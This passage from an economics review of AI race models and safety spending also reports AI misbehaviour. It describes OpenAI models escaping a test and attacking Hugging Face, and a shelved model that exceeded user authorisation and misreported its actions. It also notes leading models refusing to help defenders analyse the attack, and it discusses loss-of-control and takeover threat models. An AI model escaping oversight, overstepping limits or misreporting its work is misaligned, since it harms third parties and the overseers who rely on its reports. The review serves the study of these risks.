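where λ is the price of a unit of training and A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its unit cost. The earlier example has the same form, with β = 1, bA = 900 and λ = 1, which gives 30. If the provider has done less training than the firm wants, the firm makes up the difference.

A safer model is worth more to the firms, but the provider gets only part of that gain, through the access fee. Because it pays the full cost of its safety training, it may do too little. Suppose the fee gives the provider half the gain, and n units of its training do as much as √n units of a firm's own. As long as the firms still train for themselves, the provider then does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. The final products are no less safe, because the firms make up the difference with their own training, but each firm pays separately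 for work the provider could have done once.

Competition between the firms has the opposite effect, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The firm gains much more from this than the industry as a whole does, so each firm trains more than it would if they all coordinated to maximise total profit. With β = 1 and very similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm trains 29 percent more than the coordinated level when there are two firms, and 91 percent more when there are five.

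In the same calculation, adding firms does not make each one safer. Each of the five firms trains about 20 percent less than each of the two, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. When Tsoy's welfare measure also includes customers' gains from the products, two firms train slightly too little and five train slightly too much, but that measure leaves out harm to customers from accidents.

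### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy compares several ways for a regulator to raise safety investment.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the firms' models | Raises it if the standard is stricter than what firms would choose | Firms may give up using AI |
| Audit the provider's model | Raises it only if the standard is stricter than what firms would reach by themselves | The provider may leave the market |
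| Fine firms for accidents | Raises it by making accidents more expensive | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidise safety training | Raises it by making training cheaper | Needs public money |

A mild audit of the provider can still be useful, because it shifts training to the company that can do it once for everyone. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, which the provider raises to cover its new costs. In the earlier example, a charge equal to the expected loss from catastrophe would raise the developer's spending from 30 to 50 million, but only if the developer could afford the charge.

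The model covers errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows, and it excludes catastrophes by design. It assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, that firms are identical, that enforcement is perfect, and that the AI model doesn't help one firm drive the others out of business. Tsoy argues that extra providers would lower the access fee without changing how much anyone invests in safety. That may be true of an ordinary market, but the providers in the model aren't racing for a prize, so they gain nothing by moving money from safety to speed.

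### What buyers can and cannot see

A business can test whether an AI follows instructions, invents facts or insults customers, and it can switch to a competitor if the results are bad. But it can't easily test whether the AI would behave differently with more freedom, or whether the developer could contain it if something went wrong. Failures of this kind may be so rare that no customer encounters one before it does serious damage. Since buyers can't tell whether a developer has done the work to guard against such failures or only claims to have, they have little reason to pay more for it.

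In the earlier example, the same work improves sales and prevents catastrophe. If each goal needs different work, a developer that thinks only of sales will spend 30 million on the safety customers notice and nothing on preventing catastrophe, although spending another 40 million on the latter would be best overall.

Some harms also fall on people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of someone made without their consent. The person paying for the system may want exactly that output.

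*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the American think tank CNAS, predicts that demand for safety will depend on who is buying. Businesses and governments tend to be more cautious, while consumers often know too little to judge the risks. When a developer uses its AI internally, there is no outside buyer to demand safety.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why internal use matters. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Better monitoring would have delayed a product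 without giving customers anything they could see.

### Whether customers pay for safety

The best example of safety as a selling point is Anthropic's business with large companies. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its Claude models were more secure. Dario Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". But Amodei is selling the product, and Kahn also finds that Claude won customers largely because it was better at tasks such as coding. An accurate model that follows instructions is both safer and more useful, so it is hard to tell from sales figures whether customers chose Claude for its safety or its usefulness.

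Customers did not leave OpenAI in large numbers after the attack on Hugging Face. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), which uses payment records from American businesses, shows that 39.5 percent of them paid OpenAI in June and 42.4 percent paid Anthropic. By September the shares had risen to 40.6 and 43.8 percent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that business spending on OpenAI's models grew 2.1 percent in October, after the company had disclosed more incidents, while spending on Anthropic's grew 0.5 percent.

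Even with these figures, the incidents may have slowed OpenAI's growth. Many businesses also pay both companies. About 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the two companies' revenue, so a few large customers could matter more than the overall share.

Consumers reacted faster to a political decision. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the department. Claude, whose developer had refused to work with the department, rose to the top of Apple's American app rankings. Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2 percent below the previous week's level. Some people will switch products over a company's conduct, but these users were objecting to a military contract rather than an unsafe model.

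Price matters more to many businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that a month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its best and most expensive model at the time, the model made up only 6 percent of the text processing that businesses bought from Anthropic. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run some of their work on Chinese models that cost 60 to 90 percent less than American ones, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Businesses that hesitate to pay for measurable improvements in performance will probably pay even less for protection they can't measure.

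Safeguards can also drive customers away. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, leading American models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that the company used a Chinese model instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access, which suggests that a developer can lose fewer customers by checking who they are.

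### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*), but OpenAI decided this didn't make up for the other problems.

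An optimist can cite this as a case where a leading developer held back a more persistent model during a race. A business that lets an AI use its files and accounts needs to know what the AI has done, so honesty and staying within limits are part of the product. As customers give AI systems longer tasks, they should care more about both, and the level of safety that pays for itself should rise.

A sceptic would reply that OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company was investigating earlier incidents and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to restrict its development of new products. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, including two released the week before. And users would have noticed the problems it found. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,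 said the company wants development to be safe internally too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

The sceptical view is more convincing for the catastrophes that race models describe, because most evidence that customers pay for safety concerns reliability and security in everyday use. CNAS suggests requiring developers to disclose severe risks, including those from models they use internally, so that buyers, investors and governments can see them. It also recommends clearer liability, insurance, and government contracts that favour safe systems. An insurer would have reason to inspect how a developer contains its models, although no insurer could cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

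## How much society should spend, and how far competition falls short

Customers and insurers give a developer some reason to invest in safety, but neither makes it count the whole loss from a catastrophe. To work out how much safety effort is missing, economists compare the developer with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who has no rivals and counts everyone's losses. The planner still has to decide how much consumption to give up for safety and how fast technology should advance.

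### Why faster growth can lower total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to ever destroy itself. In its first model, which has no planner, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and the world passes through each level once. Total risk is therefore the hazard at each level times the time spent there, added up over all levels.

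Suppose, as an invented example, that the world needs ten years to get through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and is safe afterwards. The chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts five years and the chance falls to 4.9 percent. If progress stops halfway, the hazard never ends and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Going backwards doesn't help either, because a world that returned to 1924, when the hazard may have been lower, would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

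All this assumes that the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting this is that people get richer. In their second model, technology allows people to consume up to A, and a planner lets them consume only a share x of it for the sake of safety. The hazard is proportional to

Aᵅxᵝ,

where α measures how much danger new technology adds and β how much danger restraint removes. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, x halves and the hazard falls to half its old level. Restraint has to be this powerful for the argument to work. If β were no larger than α, people could keep the hazard down only by consuming less and less.

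A richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1.5, as in the illustration, quadrupling consumption makes one more dollar worth only an eighth as much, while staying alive matters at least as much as before. The hazard therefore rises while a society is poor and accepts new dangers, then falls once it is rich enough to pay to remove them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with models in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

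In the illustration, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for another 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving for good, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that by 0.7 percentage points. This small benefit from speed depends on the model's assumption of a very cautious planner. The formulas imply that consumption eventually grows by 0.8 percent a year when technology would allow 2 percent, so people give up more than half of potential growth for safety.

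### Risk from use and risk from the next step

A nuclear arsenal can cause a catastrophe in any year it exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, the danger of having a technology in use. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new technology, such as by training an AI system far more capable than any before it.

Moving faster reduces state risk, which builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation, but not the risk from a fixed set of dangerous steps. Ten experiments that each have a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe carry a total risk of 9.6 percent, whether they take five years or ten. At 1 percent each, the total falls only if some experiments are left out.

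Faster progress can also make each step more dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general formula, the hazard per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, the total risk doesn't depend on speed. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard per year and halves the number of years, so the total doubles.

A planner would respond to faster progress by spending more on safety, and total transition risk can then fall even when ζ is above 1. But this depends on one safety measure covering several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does that, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, but safety equipment doesn't if every laboratory needs its own. Much of AI safety is like the equipment, because each new model needs its own tests.

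Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) rewrote the paper under the same title, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a further version from January 2026. The rewritten paper concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if moving faster makes steps more dangerous, but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This is a strong argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't show whether AI is now advancing faster or slower than the safest rate.

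### Whether safety keeps up

The paper's main result is about speeding up everything that affects the hazard together, including vaccines, monitoring and regulation. It doesn't cover speeding up AI alone, although the newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI acceleration*, reads the 2024 version as a sign that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how speeding up AI alone can go wrong. In it, safety improves on its own timetable, so the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, survival is impossible.

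Race models also usually let safety improve with calendar time. In Gan's model, for example, developers learn as much from a month of safety research however fast capabilities grow. The growth models and the race models therefore differ in whether they assume safety depends on calendar time or on wealth and technology, and their conclusions about speed don't really conflict. For AI, calendar time seems the better assumption over short periods, because laws, institutions and careful testing take time. The Kuznets curve in the illustration turns down only after decades of rising wealth, whereas Gan's racing developers finish in 18 months.

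The wealth argument also depends on people remaining in charge. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an economy run by a powerful AI. The AI might account for the danger of further growth, but if its values were fixed before anyone recognised that danger, it might underestimate it and do too little about it.

### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in "The AI Dilemma" (2024) how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for 10 percent annual growth. His answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

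Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that a year of life in the United States was worth about five times a year's consumption in 2019. If today's consumption is set at 1 and γ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2, then a year of life is worth 6 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That value is 5 today and cannot exceed 6, so a planner would accept at most a one-in-six (17 percent) risk of extinction, even in exchange for infinite wealth. If γ were 1, the value of a year would have no upper limit, and a large enough gain in consumption could justify almost any risk.

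The acceptable risk is lower if people would get richer without AI. If consumption would quadruple anyway, a year of life would already be worth 5.75, and infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 4 percent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds growth from other sources to Jones's model and likewise finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risks.

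Longer lives can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because extra years, unlike extra consumption, don't lose most of their value when people already have plenty. If people didn't discount later years, an AI that doubled everyone's remaining years without making anyone richer would double the value of the future, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

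### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the spending worked perfectly.

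To allow for spending that works less well, Jones has a planner choose how much to spend before a single moment of danger, usually ten years away. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180, which multiply to 1.8 percent.

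His full model gives a much higher level of spending. Without spending, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The planner then spends 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
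|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| The planner also counts one future generation | 29.5% |

As spending becomes more effective, the best share to spend rises at first, then falls because the planner needs less money to get good results. If spending is ineffective enough, the best share is zero. Jones's rule of thumb multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk, in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile when the product is above 1. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If either the effectiveness of spending or the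 removable part of the risk were one-fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the planner would spend nothing.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. These results depend on ranges that Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk a billion dollars of AI safety work removes. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he couldn't give the exact right number.

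Only the result with a future generation requires caring about people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

### From the planner to the firm

A firm facing the same danger would spend less than the planner, because it counts only part of the loss. Suppose that spending S lowers the chance of catastrophe from p to pe^(−aS), where a measures how well spending works, and that a catastrophe costs society L. The planner spends until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar, which happens at

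S = ln(apL)/a.

A firm that counts a fraction f of the loss stops at ln(afpL)/a. As long as it spends anything at all, it falls short of the planner by

ln(1/f)/a.

If f is 1/1000, the shortfall is 6.9/a. Halving the risk costs 0.69/a, so the firm stops about ten halvings short of the social optimum and leaves a risk 1,000 times as high.

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. A catastrophe would kill 100 million people, which at $10 million a life is a loss of $1,000 trillion. The firm is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, so f is 1/1000. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without safety spending, and each billion dollars spent halves it. In the last row, every dollar the firm spends on safety also reduces its expected winnings from the race by three dollars.

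| | Safety spending | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | $16.1 billion | 0.00014% |
| Three such firms acting as one | $7.7 billion | 0.05% |
| One firm without a rival | $6.1 billion | 0.14% |
| One firm in a race | $4.1 billion | 0.58% |

In the illustration, the race accounts for $2 billion of the $12 billion shortfall in safety spending, and most of the rest comes from firms ignoring the public's losses. Firms that coordinated, as under Gan's common rule, would still spend less than half of what the planner would. Gan can attribute most of the pressure to the contest only because Gan's comparison leaves out the public's losses. Making firms answer for harm to outsiders would help more than banning the race in this example, although a much stronger contest could reverse this.

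The gap between a firm's spending and the planner's depends on how spending reduces risk. Under the exponential formula, the first few billions account for most of the risk reduction, so even a selfish firm spends that much. If risk fell in inverse proportion to spending, a firm with the same f would spend only about a thirtieth as much as the planner. With the baseline numbers in Jones's model, a decision-maker that counted less than about 24 percent of the loss would spend nothing on safety.

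Jones mentions taxing AI chips to pay for safety research as one possible response. Such a tax would raise money even if firms didn't care about the public, and it would also make racing more expensive.

### What the world spends

Estimates of actual safety spending are poor. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 about $100 million a year went specifically to reducing existential risk of all kinds, not just from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite this figure, think it is probably far too low for their purposes. It leaves out the consumption people forgo because of safety regulations, as well as many measures against smaller disasters that also make the largest ones less likely. It also predates ChatGPT, so it misses the growth of AI companies since then.

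Jones's model supports spending one percent of American GDP in most cases. That is about $290 billion a year, or 2,900 times Ord's figure. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) also claims a gap of more than a thousandfold in a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. The post is weak evidence, since it was written with the help of AI and its dollar amounts don't match its percentages.

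The conclusion that spending is too low doesn't depend on an accurate total. Even if the United States alone spent 100 times Ord's figure on AI safety, that would be $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of GDP. The 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* also concludes that current efforts are insufficient. Doubts about how effective the spending would be are more serious. In a third of Jones's simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing, and his model doesn't account for whether there are enough capable researchers to use hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of the spending might have to take another form, such as delaying profitable systems. Jones's comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic involves a similar loss. Americans gave up almost 4 percent of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

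### Rivals and benefits in the same model

Planner models leave out the fear of losing to a rival. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper objected that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for the Kuznets curve, because wealth makes another dollar of consumption less important without making military defeat less frightening.

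Race models usually include what the winner gains by arriving first but omit what everyone else gains when AI arrives sooner, such as better medicine. They can therefore understate the harm of a pause, since patients could lose a great deal from the delay even if developers lose little.

Some work connects how much society should spend on safety with how far competition falls short. Fudenberg and Koh combine rivalry with state risk and with profits that grow as AI improves. But their firms never become more cautious as they get richer. A firm twice as large gains twice as much from growth and loses twice as much in a disaster, so it makes the same choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points to a similar limit in its own model, which gives each unit of AI services the same value no matter how many units people already have. Gan includes rivals and both state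 risk and transition risk, which contribute equally at full speed.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the adoption of technologies with large benefits and large costs. As Jones summarises their result, delaying adoption can be best if the costs are irreversible. Waiting lets society learn about a danger before causing harm it can't undo, which is valuable even when nobody is racing.

The best pace for society could be either slower or faster than the one that suits a group of cooperating developers. The public's losses are a reason to delay more, but earlier AI could also cure people, which is a reason to delay less.

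## Objections to the single finish line and the single prize

Race models usually end when one developer reaches the goal. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Critics doubt that AI development has such a finish line, or that the winner would get much of a prize. Either objection changes how much safety effort a model predicts, but does not always increase it.

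### Models with and without a finish line

Abraham and colleagues, in a 2025 model published by the American research organisation RAND, explicitly make the usual assumption that exactly one country develops AGI and the game then ends. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, also studies a contest to move first. Other models have already dropped some of these assumptions.

| Model | What ends the race | Who gains |
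|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The first very powerful AI | One winner |
| Tan | The first deployment | One winner |
| Abraham and colleagues | The arrival of AGI | The first country, and the second to a lesser extent |
| Gan | The end of a takeoff period | One developer wins a prize, and all keep their businesses |
| Pham and colleagues | Chance, after at least five rounds | The player ahead at the end, or those tied for the lead |
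| Choi and colleagues | The end of two sales periods | Any firm with a safe system |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Only a disaster | Both firms, for as long as they avoid one |

Firms may race even without a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm ever wins, but low danger leads to what Gan calls "perpetual racing".

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took first place between then and June 2026 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

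Companies stay ahead for longer than models do, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in all. Going by Epoch's scores, OpenAI led again for about seven months in 2025, from April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

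The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* instead measures leadership by value for money, defining the frontier as the models that offer the best quality at each price. Models stay on this frontier for only a few months, and the number of developers that reach it has grown from two to eight in three years. Followers also catch up quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

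If leads are short because speed has little effect on who wins, decisiveness is low and developers should be more careful. In the example of A and B, being careful was the best response to either choice by the other when a fast developer had only a 60 percent chance of beating a careful one. Tan explains that the standard theory of investment predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, but that the players in his model hurry because a rival may act first. A developer that can compete again in a few months loses less by waiting, so uncertainty also becomes a reason to wait.

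Reputation also matters in a race with many rounds, as a second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues shows. In each round AGI arrives with some probability, and until it does, both countries earn income from ordinary AI. With the earlier numbers for this model, a country that accelerates alone gains 32 before subtracting the shared cost. If that cost is 20 and the countries choose only once, both accelerate.

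Now suppose the countries choose again in every round, and each promises to develop at the normal pace, backed by a grim trigger. A country that breaks the promise has a head start for only one round. If AGI arrives in any given round with probability a, and income from ordinary AI doesn't depend on pace, breaking the promise gains the country

32a

and costs it 20. When a is 10 percent, the gain is only 3.2, so both keep the promise. They continue to do so as long as a is below 62.5 percent.

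Repeated rounds can sustain mutual restraint only if neither country knows which round will be the last. If both know, each will accelerate in that round whatever the other has done. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so a finish line does the most harm when both countries know in advance when it will come.

Short leads can also make developers less careful. A developer that delays a model for another month of testing gives up more than half of a seven-week lead. If a model earns most of its money while it is the best available, the pressure to skip tests returns with every release, and no developer gets far enough ahead to escape it.

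The OECD also doubts that leads will stay short, because companies learn from the data their users generate, customers may find it hard to switch, and AI models may help improve themselves. Competition has already eroded in search engines and social media, and the OECD warns that the same could happen in AI.

### Invention and adoption

A country may gain more by using AI throughout its economy than by inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument about general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw on his work with Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI improves gradually, a state can remain competitive without being at the forefront.

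The OECD points out that adoption takes time because companies have to reorganise their work and invest in data and skills. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on spreading them through its economy. If so, the two countries are partly competing for different prizes.

In their model, this objection means that coming second is worth more. If adoption makes second place worth 60 instead of 20, a country gains only 16 by accelerating alone, which is less than the shared cost of 20, so normal development by both countries becomes an equilibrium. If coming second were worth more than coming first, perhaps because copying is cheap, normal development would be each country's best response whatever the other chose.

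Adoption can also reward safety directly. The OECD expects worries about security, safety and reliability to increasingly hold back the use of AI, so a country that wants its businesses to adopt AI needs systems they can trust.

The argument applies better to countries than to companies. A country without a leading developer can still become more productive, but the OECD notes that it would capture only a limited share of the profits from developing AI, and those profits are what companies race for. The country would also depend on foreign suppliers, which might raise their prices or withhold their best models. And an army could use a powerful AI long before the rest of the economy had adapted to it.

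### Whether anyone can win the prize

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They then describe three barriers that state would face in achieving a worthwhile victory.

- War. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. If the rival can steal the research, it may keep up without attacking, but then the leader has no decisive advantage.
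- Loss of control. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that can defeat armies is a threat to its makers too.
- Concentration of power. The few people in control of the AI would have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign states. A democracy could win the race and cease to be one.

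These barriers make the prize worth less, which weakens the reason to cut safety. In the example of A and B, both being careful becomes an equilibrium if the value of the prize falls from 100 to below about 41. Suppose a winner in control of its AI has a 60 percent chance of avoiding war and a 60 percent chance of keeping its political system. The prize is then worth 36 on average, before counting the harm from a war. But both being fast is still an equilibrium, because a careful developer facing a fast rival would rarely win even the smaller prize.

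Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might build the system anyway. In their example, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, building is the less dangerous choice. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would make building the more dangerous choice.

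Katzke and Futerman believe such an agreement is possible partly because inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Katzke and Futerman's view fits a separate government project, but Vaynman and Volpe's fits today's companies better, since a company can sell a model to businesses and use the same one for research.

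In another chapter, James Fearon questions whether AI would give a state a decisive advantage. He argues that even a very capable AI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the rival could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways. If he is right, states have less reason both to race and to attack the state in the lead. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could still lead to war.

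The threat of attack can also reduce safety effort. In Root's simplest model of the United States and China, each country sabotages the other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. A leader that expects sabotage has reason to finish quickly and hide its work, which leaves less time for testing and makes outside checks harder.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could help cause one, and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives examples of how common such language has become in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the paper concludes that China doesn't yet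 seem determined to race to superintelligence.

Such language could matter a lot in a Stag Hunt. In the earlier game with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a side held back if it thought its rival was at least 44 percent likely to do the same. Speeches that lowered this estimate from 50 to 40 percent would start a race, even though neither side's interests had changed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because both sides would race anyway.

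One reply is that the word "race" describes something real. Abraham and colleagues cite a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. American companies would have reason to compete with one another even if no politician mentioned China. The criticism is therefore stronger against unsupported claims about a rival's intentions than against the word "race".

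### Danger after arrival

Models with a finish line usually include danger only until a developer crosses it. But even if the winner avoids a catastrophe on the way, the world may still be dangerous afterwards. Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. That threat could grow as the technology spreads, however careful the first developer was. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping its options open afterwards, rather than on winning.

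Continuing danger makes arrival worth less. Suppose the prize of 100 in the example of A and B is an income of 5 a year, discounted at 5 percent. If a catastrophe can still end that income, with a hazard of h a year, the prize is worth

5/(0.05 + h).

A hazard of 5 percent a year halves the value of the prize from 100 to 50. Above about 7.2 percent, the prize is worth less than 41, and it becomes an equilibrium for both developers to be careful.

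Safety effort is more valuable still if it also lowers the later hazard. Suppose this hazard is 1 percent a year after a careful developer wins and 5 percent after a fast one does. The prize is then worth 83 to a careful winner and 50 to a fast one that avoids an immediate catastrophe. A developer facing a careful rival expects 42 by being careful and 27 by being fast, compared with 50 and 63 in the original example.

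Developers would race harder if the winner could use its AI to end the danger, for instance by preventing others from building unsafe systems, because finishing first would then be worth more. But the winner would need a large enough lead to act before anyone else finished.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The most serious reply to the evidence of short leads is that future leads may last longer. Once AI systems do much of the research, a developer with better AI can also do better research, so a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can catch up. The race would then have a finish line at that point.

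Faster progress by itself can widen a leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the leader is always 3.5 points ahead. If the pace of each doubles every year, the gap grows from about 4 points to about 31 in three years, although the follower is still only three months behind. The lead in time grows only if the leader's better AI speeds up the leader's research more than rivals can speed up theirs by copying, buying or stealing the results.

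A developer that has pulled far ahead can take more safety precautions, but developers that expect a small lead to become decisive have the most reason to compete for it while they are still level. The most dangerous time may be just before AI research starts to speed itself up, when nobody yet has a comfortable lead.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an early stage of this process may already have begun, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. However, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived at roughly the same time, so AI-assisted research need not be the cause.

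Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were speeding up research more and more, that pace should keep rising. The four-month lag of open-weight models also suggests that followers can still keep up.

A straight line doesn't rule out the feedback, because an extra point on the index may be worth more to researchers at higher levels of capability. AI might also be helping them a great deal while the remaining problems get harder. The index mostly covers released models, and a leader that was pulling away could keep its best research systems private.

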